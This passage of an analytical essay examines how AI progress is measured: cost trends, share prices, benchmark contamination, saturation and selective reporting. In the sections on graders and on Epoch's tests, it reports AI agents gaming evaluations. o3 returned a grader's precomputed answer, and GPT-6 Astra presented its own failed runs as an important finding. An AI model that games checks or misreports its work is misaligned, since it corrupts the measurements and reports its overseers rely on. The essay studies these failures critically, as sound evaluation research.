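C₀ is the cost of the earlier model, *g* is the factor by which costs fall each year, *t* is the number of years between the two models, and *q* is the allowance for the newer model's lower quality. Amodei used a full year, but the training dates he gives are seven to eleven months apart. If *t* is nine months (0.75 years), costs fall by a factor of 4^0.75, or 2.8. He did not disclose Sonnet's exact cost, so the table uses three values.

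| Assumed cost of Sonnet | Trend cost if V3 is equally good (q = 1) | Trend cost if V3 is a factor of two behind (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $7.1 million | $3.5 million |
| $30 million | $10.6 million | $5.3 million |
| $50 million | $17.7 million | $8.8 million |

V3's actual cost of $5.6 million falls within this range. Under the assumptions most favorable to DeepSeek, V3 cost about a third of what the trend predicted, which would put the company ten months ahead of the trend. Under the least favorable assumptions, it cost 1.6 times the predicted amount.

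The expected cost depends as much on the yearly factor as on Sonnet's cost. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated the factor at 1.68 for algorithms alone. If Sonnet cost $30 million, and with the allowance for quality, that factor gives an expected cost of $10.2 million. Epoch AI's more recent best guess of 10 gives $2.7 million.

Amodei's allowance for quality is also debatable. In the R1 paper's comparison, V3 trailed a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a test of repairing real software, by 42.0% to 50.8%, but beat it on AIME by 39.2% to 16.0%. V3 had learned some of its mathematical reasoning from an R1 model, so its lead on AIME does not come from cheap pretraining alone. Amodei also had reasons to play V3 down, because he ran a competitor and wrote his essay to defend export controls. But even without his allowance, the surprise is at most about threefold on these figures, far below the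 17-fold or 340-fold savings in the press comparisons.

### Which of the efficiency gains were real

DeepSeek's engineering was good, and the people who deflated the headline said so. Amodei singled out two advances in V3.

One was in its "mixture of experts". V3 consists of many sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for each token, so a token needs about as much computation as in a far smaller model. Such models tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. Developers usually add a penalty during training to prevent this, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only the choice of experts. After every training step, the system lowered the bonus of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. DeepSeek kept only a very small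 penalty as a backup.

The other advance reduced the memory V3 needs to answer. A language model stores data about every earlier token in a conversation in a key-value cache. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed version and reconstructs the rest when needed. Patel and colleagues put the saving at about 93%, which cuts the cost of running the model more than the cost of training it. The $5.58 million excludes the months of work DeepSeek spent developing the method, which it had introduced in an earlier model.

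V3's developers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and are faster to process. They scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between machines. DeepSeek's report presents V3 as the first proof that 8-bit training works at very large scale. Patel and colleagues reply that leading American developers had been using 8-bit training for some time.

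These methods raised algorithmic efficiency, the *A* in effective compute. Patel and colleagues expected Western companies to copy them almost immediately. In its report, DeepSeek attributed the gains to its own engineering, so the episode is not evidence of AI-driven feedback.

Nvidia's shares fell on the news of DeepSeek's better algorithms, so anyone using the share price to gauge AI progress would have got the direction wrong.

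The fall may have been a mistake even as a forecast of chip sales. Kahn brought up the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently tends to increase total consumption of it. If efficiency quadruples, each piece of AI work needs a quarter of the chips. Demand for chips then falls by 25% if customers buy three times as much AI work, but rises by 50% if they buy six times as much. Patel and colleagues saw signs of rising demand within days, as the price of using H100s rose. By the autumn of 2026 Nvidia's value had peaked at about $5.7 trillion, roughly twice what it was after the DeepSeek shock.

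### Two slowdowns that did not last

A few weeks before the DeepSeek shock, the popular view was that AI progress was slowing. In November 2024 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, said that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Commentators said that scaling had "hit a wall".

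The reports were partly right. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users found the improvement modest. But OpenAI had already previewed o1 in September 2024 and announced the much stronger o3 that December. In the R1 paper's comparison, GPT-4o, from May 2024, solved 9.3% of the AIME problems, and the December version of o1 solved 79.2%. So progress from one stage of training probably slowed while models as a whole improved faster than before.

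Patel and colleagues remarked on how quickly the story reversed. In December people said that the scaling laws were broken. By the end of January they said that algorithms were improving too fast, which was also supposed to be bad for Nvidia. On METR's long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubles every 207 days, the horizon grows by about 26% in ten weeks. The trend could hardly have changed enough in that time to justify both stories.

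Opinion swung again when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users and commentators were disappointed, and some took the model as a sign that progress had stalled. This was partly because people expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had released several strong models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On the same 207-day doubling trend, the time horizon should have grown about 19-fold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-5's, but only about 1.5-fold between o3's release in April 2025 and GPT-5's. Steady progress can therefore look large or small depending on which earlier model people use for comparison.

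METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for o3. That was slightly below the trend, though such estimates have wide error margins. Later models were well above the trend. METR put GPT-5.2, from December 2025, at about 6.5 hours, compared with about 4 if the trend is extended from o3, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, compared with about 5. METR had changed its set of tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a stall.

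Both episodes were missed signals. Public opinion mostly reflects how a release compares with what people expected. Expectations can rise faster than the models improve, so people can be disappointed by a release even while AI progress is accelerating.

### The sell-off of 5 November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and AI shares had one of their worst days in years. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD lost 9.3% and 17.3%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, which buy AI chips in huge quantities, each lost between 2% and 4%.

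Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) gives reasons for the fall that are unrelated to the speed of research. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared that this would slow the construction of data centres. UBS analysts thought that pauses in building could put about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller firms that rent out computing power to raise money. Investors also doubted that the enormous spending on AI would pay off.

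The timing also makes METR's finding an unlikely cause. Technology shares had started to fall the day before, and Reuters published its explanation about an hour before AP (2026) reported the finding. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares that day, so investors could respond to the news only indirectly, for instance by trading shares in Amazon or Google, which had both invested billions in the company.

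Investors had some reason to react, because fewer data centres would mean less training compute and slower progress later. In *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, Oreskovic (2026) quotes an analyst who now expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. But a large fall in share prices can correspond to a small delay in research. If a developer's effective compute grows 12× a year, as in the first section's example, a one-time 30% cut in its training compute would set it back about seven weeks.

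### What share prices do measure

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. In the simplest textbook model, its price is

P = D / (r − g)

where *D* is next year's payout to shareholders, *r* is the yearly return that investors demand, and *g* is the rate at which they expect payouts to grow. With a payout of $1, a required return of 8% and growth of 5%, the share is worth $33. If the required return rises to 9%, because credit has become dearer or the business looks riskier, the price drops to $25. It also drops to $25 if expected growth slips to 4%. The speed of AI research appears nowhere in the formula. It can affect the price only by changing what investors expect to earn or the risk they see.

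For Nvidia, those expectations depend mainly on how many chips customers will buy. A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of Amodei's essay posted on the forum LessWrong, asked why investors expected trillions of dollars in revenue for Nvidia if a leading model cost only tens of millions to train. Much of the answer is that companies also buy chips to test ideas and serve users. Nvidia's share price is therefore some evidence about how fast computing power will grow, but much weaker evidence about progress in algorithms, and it cannot show who or what is improving them.

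News of rapid progress sometimes pushes prices down. CBS News reported in *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* that on 14 September 2026 Nvidia fell 3.4% and the memory-chip maker Micron fell 5.3% after AI executives called for slower development. Amodei was among those who thought the pace was too fast. Investors worried that spending on AI would not last.

False alarms are possible too, because cheap credit or a shortage of chips can lift AI shares without any change in research. Revenue, which investors watch closely, can also mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This apparent acceleration may partly reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total, since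 Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

Suppose, for example, that one company has 90% of an industry's revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another has 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth has sped up. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it earns most of the revenue. If it can, the industry as a whole really will be growing faster than before.

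Share prices can also fail to reflect real acceleration when competition passes the benefits to customers. Todd notes that competition from open models tends to keep the price of AI below its value to users. If a company doubled the speed of its research but competitors copied each advance within months, it might have to cut its prices as fast as its models improved. Its profits, and so its share price, could then stay flat while AI progress sped up.

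## Benchmark scores that overstate progress

Benchmark scores measure what a model can do far more directly than share prices do, and most public claims of acceleration are based on them. But a score can rise without any gain in ability if the model saw the answers during training or found a way to pass the grader without doing the task, or if the developer ran the test many times and published only the best result.

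### How leaked questions raise a score

Developers train language models on text from the internet, where most benchmarks end up, along with solutions and discussion. Test questions therefore get into training data even when nobody intends to cheat. Coding tests are especially exposed because many of their tasks come from public software projects, which developers want in the training data anyway. Some benchmark designers mark their files with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find and remove them. This fails if somebody reposts the questions without the string or if a developer doesn't filter for it.

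Suppose that a share *c* of the questions has leaked, that the model always solves those, and that it solves a share *p* of the rest. Its score is then

s = c + (1 − c)p

If the model can solve half the questions without having seen them, but a fifth have leaked and it gets all of those right, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Converting the extra ten points into time requires the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which straightens the S-shaped curve from the first section. A score of 50% is 0 logits and a score of 60% is 0.41. If ability rises by one logit a year, the leak overstates progress by about five months.

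The timing of the leak matters as much as its size for detecting acceleration. In this example, ability rises by exactly one logit a year.

| Year | True ability (logits) | Score with no leak | Score if 20% leaked before the first test | Score if 20% leaked just before the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% | 42% | 27% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 78% | 78% |

A leak just before the last test makes the second year's gain look like 1.29 logits, a false speed-up of 29%. Another year of data would show the gain falling back to 0.96. If the leak was there from the start, the apparent gains are 0.75 logits in the first year and 0.89 in the second, so progress seems to speed up even though both gains are understated.

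The formula also assumes that leaks are spread evenly over easy and hard questions. If the model would have solved all of the leaked fifth anyway, its score would stay at 50%. If it would have failed all of them, its score would rise to 70%.

### Detecting a leak

One method is to write a fresh twin of the benchmark, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and see whether the score drops. If the model scores *s* on the original and *t* on the twin, the leaked share is

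c = (s − t) / (1 − t)

Scores of 60% and 50% give c = 0.2, as they should, but chance can also produce a gap between the two scores. That gap is typically about 3 points when each version has 500 questions, so a 10-point drop is convincing. With 100 questions in each, the typical gap is about 7 points, and a 10-point drop could easily be luck.

It is also hard to make a twin that is equally difficult. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The game is nearly a decade old, so the models had read a lot about it, and the researchers then tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel.

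Astra did better in the sequel than in the original, which seems to rule out memory as the explanation for its skill, but the sequel's hardest setting is also easier. Top human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and about 95% in the sequel, a difference of 1.2 logits, while Astra improved by 1.0 logits. On this rough comparison, knowing the original was worth about 0.2 logits to Astra, so most of its skill did not come from memory.

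A second method compares a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. A sharp drop in scores after the cutoff suggests that the model memorized the older questions, although the newer ones may simply be harder. The method doesn't work on an old benchmark whose questions all predate the cutoff.

Testers can also check for verbatim recall. If a model can recite a solution that wasn't given in the prompt, down to the wording of the comments, the solution was almost certainly in its training data. Failing this test doesn't rule out contamination, because a model can benefit from having seen an answer without being able to recite it.

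### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented recent case of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of whether AI could do a programmer's work. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took problems that volunteers had reported and fixed in 12 public Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. It passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests, which mostly come from the human fix. In 2024 OpenAI paid for three experts to review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

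OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company would stop reporting scores on the test. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one.

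| Finding among the 138 audited problems | Share |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description does not mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% |
| Total flawed | 59.4% |

The 59.4% is a share of only the problems OpenAI selected as hard for o3. That amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%.

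On their own, such flaws lower scores, because they cause correct solutions to fail. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions. A programmer who solved the problem correctly but gave the function another name would fail. A model trained on the original fix could reproduce the expected name, so the flawed problems happen to be a fairly good way to detect contamination.

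GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one required an undocumented setting called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning included the detail that this setting was probably added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. Memorization could therefore explain the entire rise, but it may explain less, because earlier models may have solved some of these problems too.

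OpenAI then tested for leaks directly by having GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns per problem, with GPT-5 changing its approach as it went. All three could reproduce parts of the original material. Claude quoted a comment from the human fix word for word. Gemini, given only a problem's identification number, produced the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them to the models, OpenAI used a second model to check for that and reviewed the published examples by hand.

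This proves that some problems had leaked to models from three companies, but it does not give the share *c* needed to correct the scores.

Scores kept rising after OpenAI stopped using the test. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that an independent tester measured 95% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. If none of the 82 flawed problems were solvable from the description, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82 to reach 95%. Some of those passes may be skilled guesswork, because a strong programmer can often work out what names a project's maintainers would choose. But an increase from 84% to 95% on this test is poor evidence of better programming.

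OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It had found fewer leaks there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test as well and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249.

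Some broken tasks lower the score because their overly strict tests reject good work, while others raise it because their weak tests accept incomplete work. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of them, whether through weak tests, good guesses or memorized answers. But broken tasks cannot explain most of a 57-point rise, so much of the improvement was real.

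These two tests are not unusually bad. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed eight other benchmarks in October 2026, it approved one, found three flawed and could not get enough information to judge the other four.

Private questions avoid most leaks but have other problems. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on code licensed from companies, which is not on the public internet. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 38.8% of attempts. Its predecessor's 95% was on easier tasks, so contamination may not explain the whole difference. Real-SWE also has only ten tasks, so the choice of tasks alone could move the result by 15 points. The company that sells the test also designed it.

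### Agents that exploit the grader

A model can also score highly without having trained on the answers, by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. In early 2025, the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels did this by reusing correct answers left in memory. This problem, called reward hacking, has grown as developers test models as agents, which can run programs, read files and sometimes edit the code that grades them.

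In June 2025, METR published some of the first good measurements of how often a model exploits the scoring of its tasks. On METR's set of AI research tasks, o3 did so in 39 of 128 attempts, or 30%. On a larger and more varied set of software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087, or 0.7%. In one task that asked for a faster program, o3 found the correct answer that the grader had already computed and returned it. METR thinks the rate was probably higher on the research tasks because o3 could see the scoring code in them.

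If a grader missed all of these exploits, the error would depend heavily on the set of tasks. For a model that can honestly pass half of the tasks, and assuming progress of one logit a year, exploits in 0.7% of attempts would add at most ten days of false progress. Exploits in 30% of attempts would add about 17 months if they all turned failures into passes, and about seven months if half of them occurred in attempts that would have succeeded anyway. Readers have no standard correction to apply to a published score, so testers have to inspect what the agents did.

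Weak grading can be just as damaging when no agent tries to cheat. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The agents reviewing the benchmark judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, while the human engineers judged it to be the main fault in 9.4%. An agent that stops too early on such a task gets full marks, even if it never noticed the loophole.

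A weak scoring rule can badly inflate benchmark results. In one contest, agents write a JavaScript engine, the part of a web browser that runs programs, and the organisers score it on 91,280 small tests. At first they counted most tests as passed if the engine finished without reporting an error, and a program that did nothing passed roughly 79% of the tests. They then required a signal that each test had run to the end, and the same program scored zero. They also added secret calculations, different in every scoring run, to catch engines that fake their results.

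Benchmark scores can misstate acceleration if the rate of exploits changes from one model to the next. Better agents are better at finding loopholes, so a weak grader can make steady progress look like a leap. Repairing the grader can make a real improvement look like a stall.

### Choosing which result to publish

Even with an accurate grader, a model's score varies slightly between runs because language models generate text partly at random. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Its score will typically vary by about five points between runs. If the developer runs the test ten times and publishes the best result, the expected score is about 58%, which overstates progress by nearly four months. Companies can also test many versions of a model on a public leaderboard and reveal only the best one.

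Extra computing power has a larger effect. A reasoning model usually does better if it can think for longer or make several attempts, so a single score means little unless readers know how much computing power the model had.

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it said the model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI. The next-best model had solved 2%. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it independently and found that it solved about 10%.

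Chance cannot explain a 15-point gap, since it would typically account for only about 4 points. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* gives two better explanations. Epoch AI used a newer version of the benchmark with 290 problems, while OpenAI's figure may have come from the earlier version with 180. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had announced. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier o3 on its own puzzles, said every released version used less computing power than that one. An OpenAI employee said the company had adjusted the product for speed and everyday use.

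OpenAI's research chief disclosed at the launch that the 25% came from an internal test with "aggressive" computing settings. But the score circulated without that qualification, and most people compared it with the 2% that earlier models had achieved under ordinary conditions. In logits, the announced jump from 2% to 25% is 2.8, while the jump from 2% to the released model's 10% is 1.7, so roughly 40% of the apparent gain disappeared.

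OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch AI could reveal this, and OpenAI gave it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding. Epoch AI did not explain OpenAI's rights to the data until even later. Readers in December 2024 therefore lacked a fact they needed to judge the score. This does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the differences in compute and in the test itself may be enough to explain the gap.

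The same problem came back in October 2026. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's latest set of interactive puzzles. The foundation recorded 62.7% with its standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own system. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score.

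The adapter lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next, as OpenAI's products may normally do, so the software vendor MindStudio does not consider using it unfair in itself. The objection is to OpenAI's chart, which put the 99.9% beside scores that older models had earned under less favourable conditions. The 99.9% is probably the right figure for judging what Astra can do, but measuring how fast models are improving requires testing both generations with the same set-up.

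Developers also choose which figures to report for their rivals and which results to leave out. Anthropic's documentation gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, which independent data did not confirm, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of professional work that it had held up as exemplary in February, EconoTimes reports. The omission may be innocent, but a trend line made only from published scores will tend to miss poor results.

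Benchmark scores are more useful when reported with the time taken per task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These times show that the gain did not come from letting the new model run for longer.

### The Erdős problems and Google's operating system

Some of the most striking claims rest on a single achievement rather than a benchmark. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had helped to settle ten problems "listed as open" on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, went further and said GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had been open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers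 repeated the claim, according to The Decoder.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems. Weil deleted it.

Some critics then understated what GPT-5 had done. The model had supplied references, and people had falsely claimed that its answers were original. Finding a forgotten proof that the keeper of the list had missed is also useful work. Yet Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had copied answers from the internet and passed them off as its own, and took the affair as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting less clear. AI tools later helped move about 100 problems on the site to the "solved" column. Most of that help was literature search, though in many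 cases the models combined known theorems into a new argument.

AI has since solved much bigger problems. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) covers a computer-checked proof by OpenAI's AI of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. In the same month, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers from 1859. The announced proof was produced with Anthropic's Claude in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The October 2025 error concerned one claim about ten problems, and anyone who concluded from it that AI could not do original mathematics was wrong within about a year.

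Epoch AI has now turned the Erdős problems into a formal benchmark. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* counts 652 unsolved problems among the 1,217 on Bloom's site. Unsolved problems are a good defence against contamination because there should be no answer to leak. But this depends on the list being accurate, and the October episode happened because some problems listed as unsolved had already been solved.

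Google's claim that its AI agents had built an operating system is harder to assess because the company released neither the code nor the logs of the agents' work. Operating systems range from student projects to products with tens of millions of lines of code, and a model could have learned from the many complete examples on the internet. Outsiders would need the code to measure how much of the system is new and how well it works, and the logs to tell how often people stepped in and how many attempts failed first. The claim may well be true, and agents were doing very large programming jobs by 2026, but it cannot be used to measure how fast AI is improving.

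### Epoch AI's grading of real work

Epoch AI has tried to avoid many of these problems by giving models tasks from its staff's work and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and investigating data centres. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

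Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work, so the score does not mean that the models could do 65% of the job. In one experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An automatic grader that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report could easily have passed this work.

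Scores can also understate progress when a benchmark leaves out tasks that AI has mastered. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Including that task with a score of 100% would have raised the model's average from 65% to about 68%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, gave results for the next generation. None of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

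A single index can also hide differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). Its strength in mathematics made up the difference, but very little of Epoch AI's daily work is solving mathematics problems.

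## Tests too easy to register further progress

Leaked questions and weak graders make progress look faster than it is, whereas saturation, when models get almost everything right, hides it.

Faulty questions lower the ceiling further, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. If a share *f* of the questions is faulty and no model passes those, the expected score is

s = (1 − f) / (1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is ability in logits, measured from the difficulty of the sound questions. With 5% of the questions faulty, steady and accelerating progress look like this:

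| Year | Steady ability | Score | Accelerating ability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 83.7% | 2 | 83.7% |
| 1 | 3 | 90.5% | 3 | 90.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 93.3% | 5 | 94.4% |

If progress is steady, the yearly gain falls from 6.8 points in the first year to 2.8 in the second. If the pace of progress doubles in the second year, the gain still falls, to 3.9 points. No improvement could have matched the first year's gain, because only 4.5 points remained below the ceiling of 95%. On a test of 500 questions, chance typically moves a score in this range by about 1.1 points, which is as large as the difference between the final scores under steady and accelerating progress.

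Converting the scores to logits solves the problem only if the tester knows how many questions are faulty. A tester who assumed that none were faulty would calculate gains of 0.62 and 0.38 logits for the steady case, a false slowdown of nearly 40%. One who guessed that 3% were faulty would still see a slowdown of about a quarter. Such errors are likely, given that OpenAI's AI reviewers and human engineers differed by seven percentage points on the share of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

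### METR's time horizons near the ceiling

METR's time horizon has a ceiling, even though human working time has no maximum, because METR's set of tasks has a longest task. A model that passes nearly all the tasks has reached that ceiling.

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, of which only 14 would take a person eight hours or more. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) raised the total to 228 and the number of long tasks to 31. METR added 73 tasks, and it dropped 15 and revised 53, generally because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that models could exploit. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated time horizon to 2.3 times.

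In its next quarterly update, *Progress Report* (2026), METR called even the new suite "nearly saturated". It had tested Opus 4.6 by then, and in May 2026 it added Claude Mythos Preview, for which it gave a minimum instead of a single estimate.

| Model | Suite | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Revised | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
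| Claude Opus 4.6 | Revised | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Revised | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

If time horizons double every 131 days, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 16 months of progress and the one for Mythos Preview about a year. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), no task in the suite took longer than 30 hours. The upper limits of 66 and 55 hours therefore depend on extrapolating beyond any task a model had attempted.

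A rough calculation shows how much the intervals widen when few tasks are near the model's horizon. A model's horizon at 50% success is five times its horizon at 80%, so each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by about 0.6. With 30 tasks near the horizon, chance in the selection of tasks gives a 95% interval that extends by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. With five tasks, the factor is nearly eight. Running the model again on the same tasks helps little, because it tends to repeat its successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have agreed in about 60%.

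Near the ceiling, the horizon estimate also depends on very short tasks, which should not matter. METR's formula assumes that a strong model almost never fails them. When a model does fail a few, the fitted curve becomes shallower and crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it now passed more tasks.

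The choice of tasks matters even more. Leaving out the 34 tasks that METR had made public reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, but barely changed most other models' horizons. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. The full set of tasks therefore implies a doubling time of about 60 days. The private tasks alone imply about 145 days, assuming that Opus 4.5's horizon stays the same. An observer could have reported either a dramatic acceleration or none from the same test runs.

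In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) treated the 12-hour figure as a missed signal. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March that forecast looked too low. AI agents had already written a web browser and a compiler. The results were imperfect, but these were well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months. Cotra doubted that METR could create tasks hard enough to measure the best agents through the end of 2026.

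### Timing people on long tasks

Harder tasks are expensive to add because METR needs to measure how long they take people. It has typically had about four people attempt each task. At that rate, a 40-hour task requires 160 hours of skilled work, and 30 such tasks require 4,800 hours, about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, they would cost $480,000. Failed attempts also cost money, even though METR averages only the successful ones to estimate how long a task takes.

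METR had valid time measurements for about 71% of all its tasks but for only 5 of the 31 long ones, so most long tasks have estimated times. Measured and estimated times are both noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual measurements fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

Noise of this size biases the results even when errors are as likely to be high as low. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times METR overestimated, so a model that passes them gets too much credit. METR's best guess was that correcting for this would cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out no cut at all or one as large as 60%. Treating every long task as an eight-hour task cut recent horizons by only 10–15%, so a few greatly overestimated times cannot account for the high estimates.

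Counting failed attempts has the opposite effect. People who give up would probably have needed longer than those who succeed, so averaging only the successes underestimates how long a task takes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

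A uniform error in the human times would not hide an acceleration, because it would leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

An error that grows with task length is more dangerous, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error with the available data. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If those people worked twice as fast as the people who did the easier tasks, the longest tasks would look half as long as they should, and the recent part of the trend would be missing one doubling of the horizon.

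### How a new test can put a false break in a trend

Replacing a saturated test makes progress measurable again, but it can also make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose a developer replaces the test in the first example with a flawless one that is four logits harder. A model with an ability of 4 scores 50% on the new test, and its successors with abilities of 5 and 6 score 73% and 88%. The yearly gain jumps from 2.8 points to 23, although ability has risen by one logit every year.

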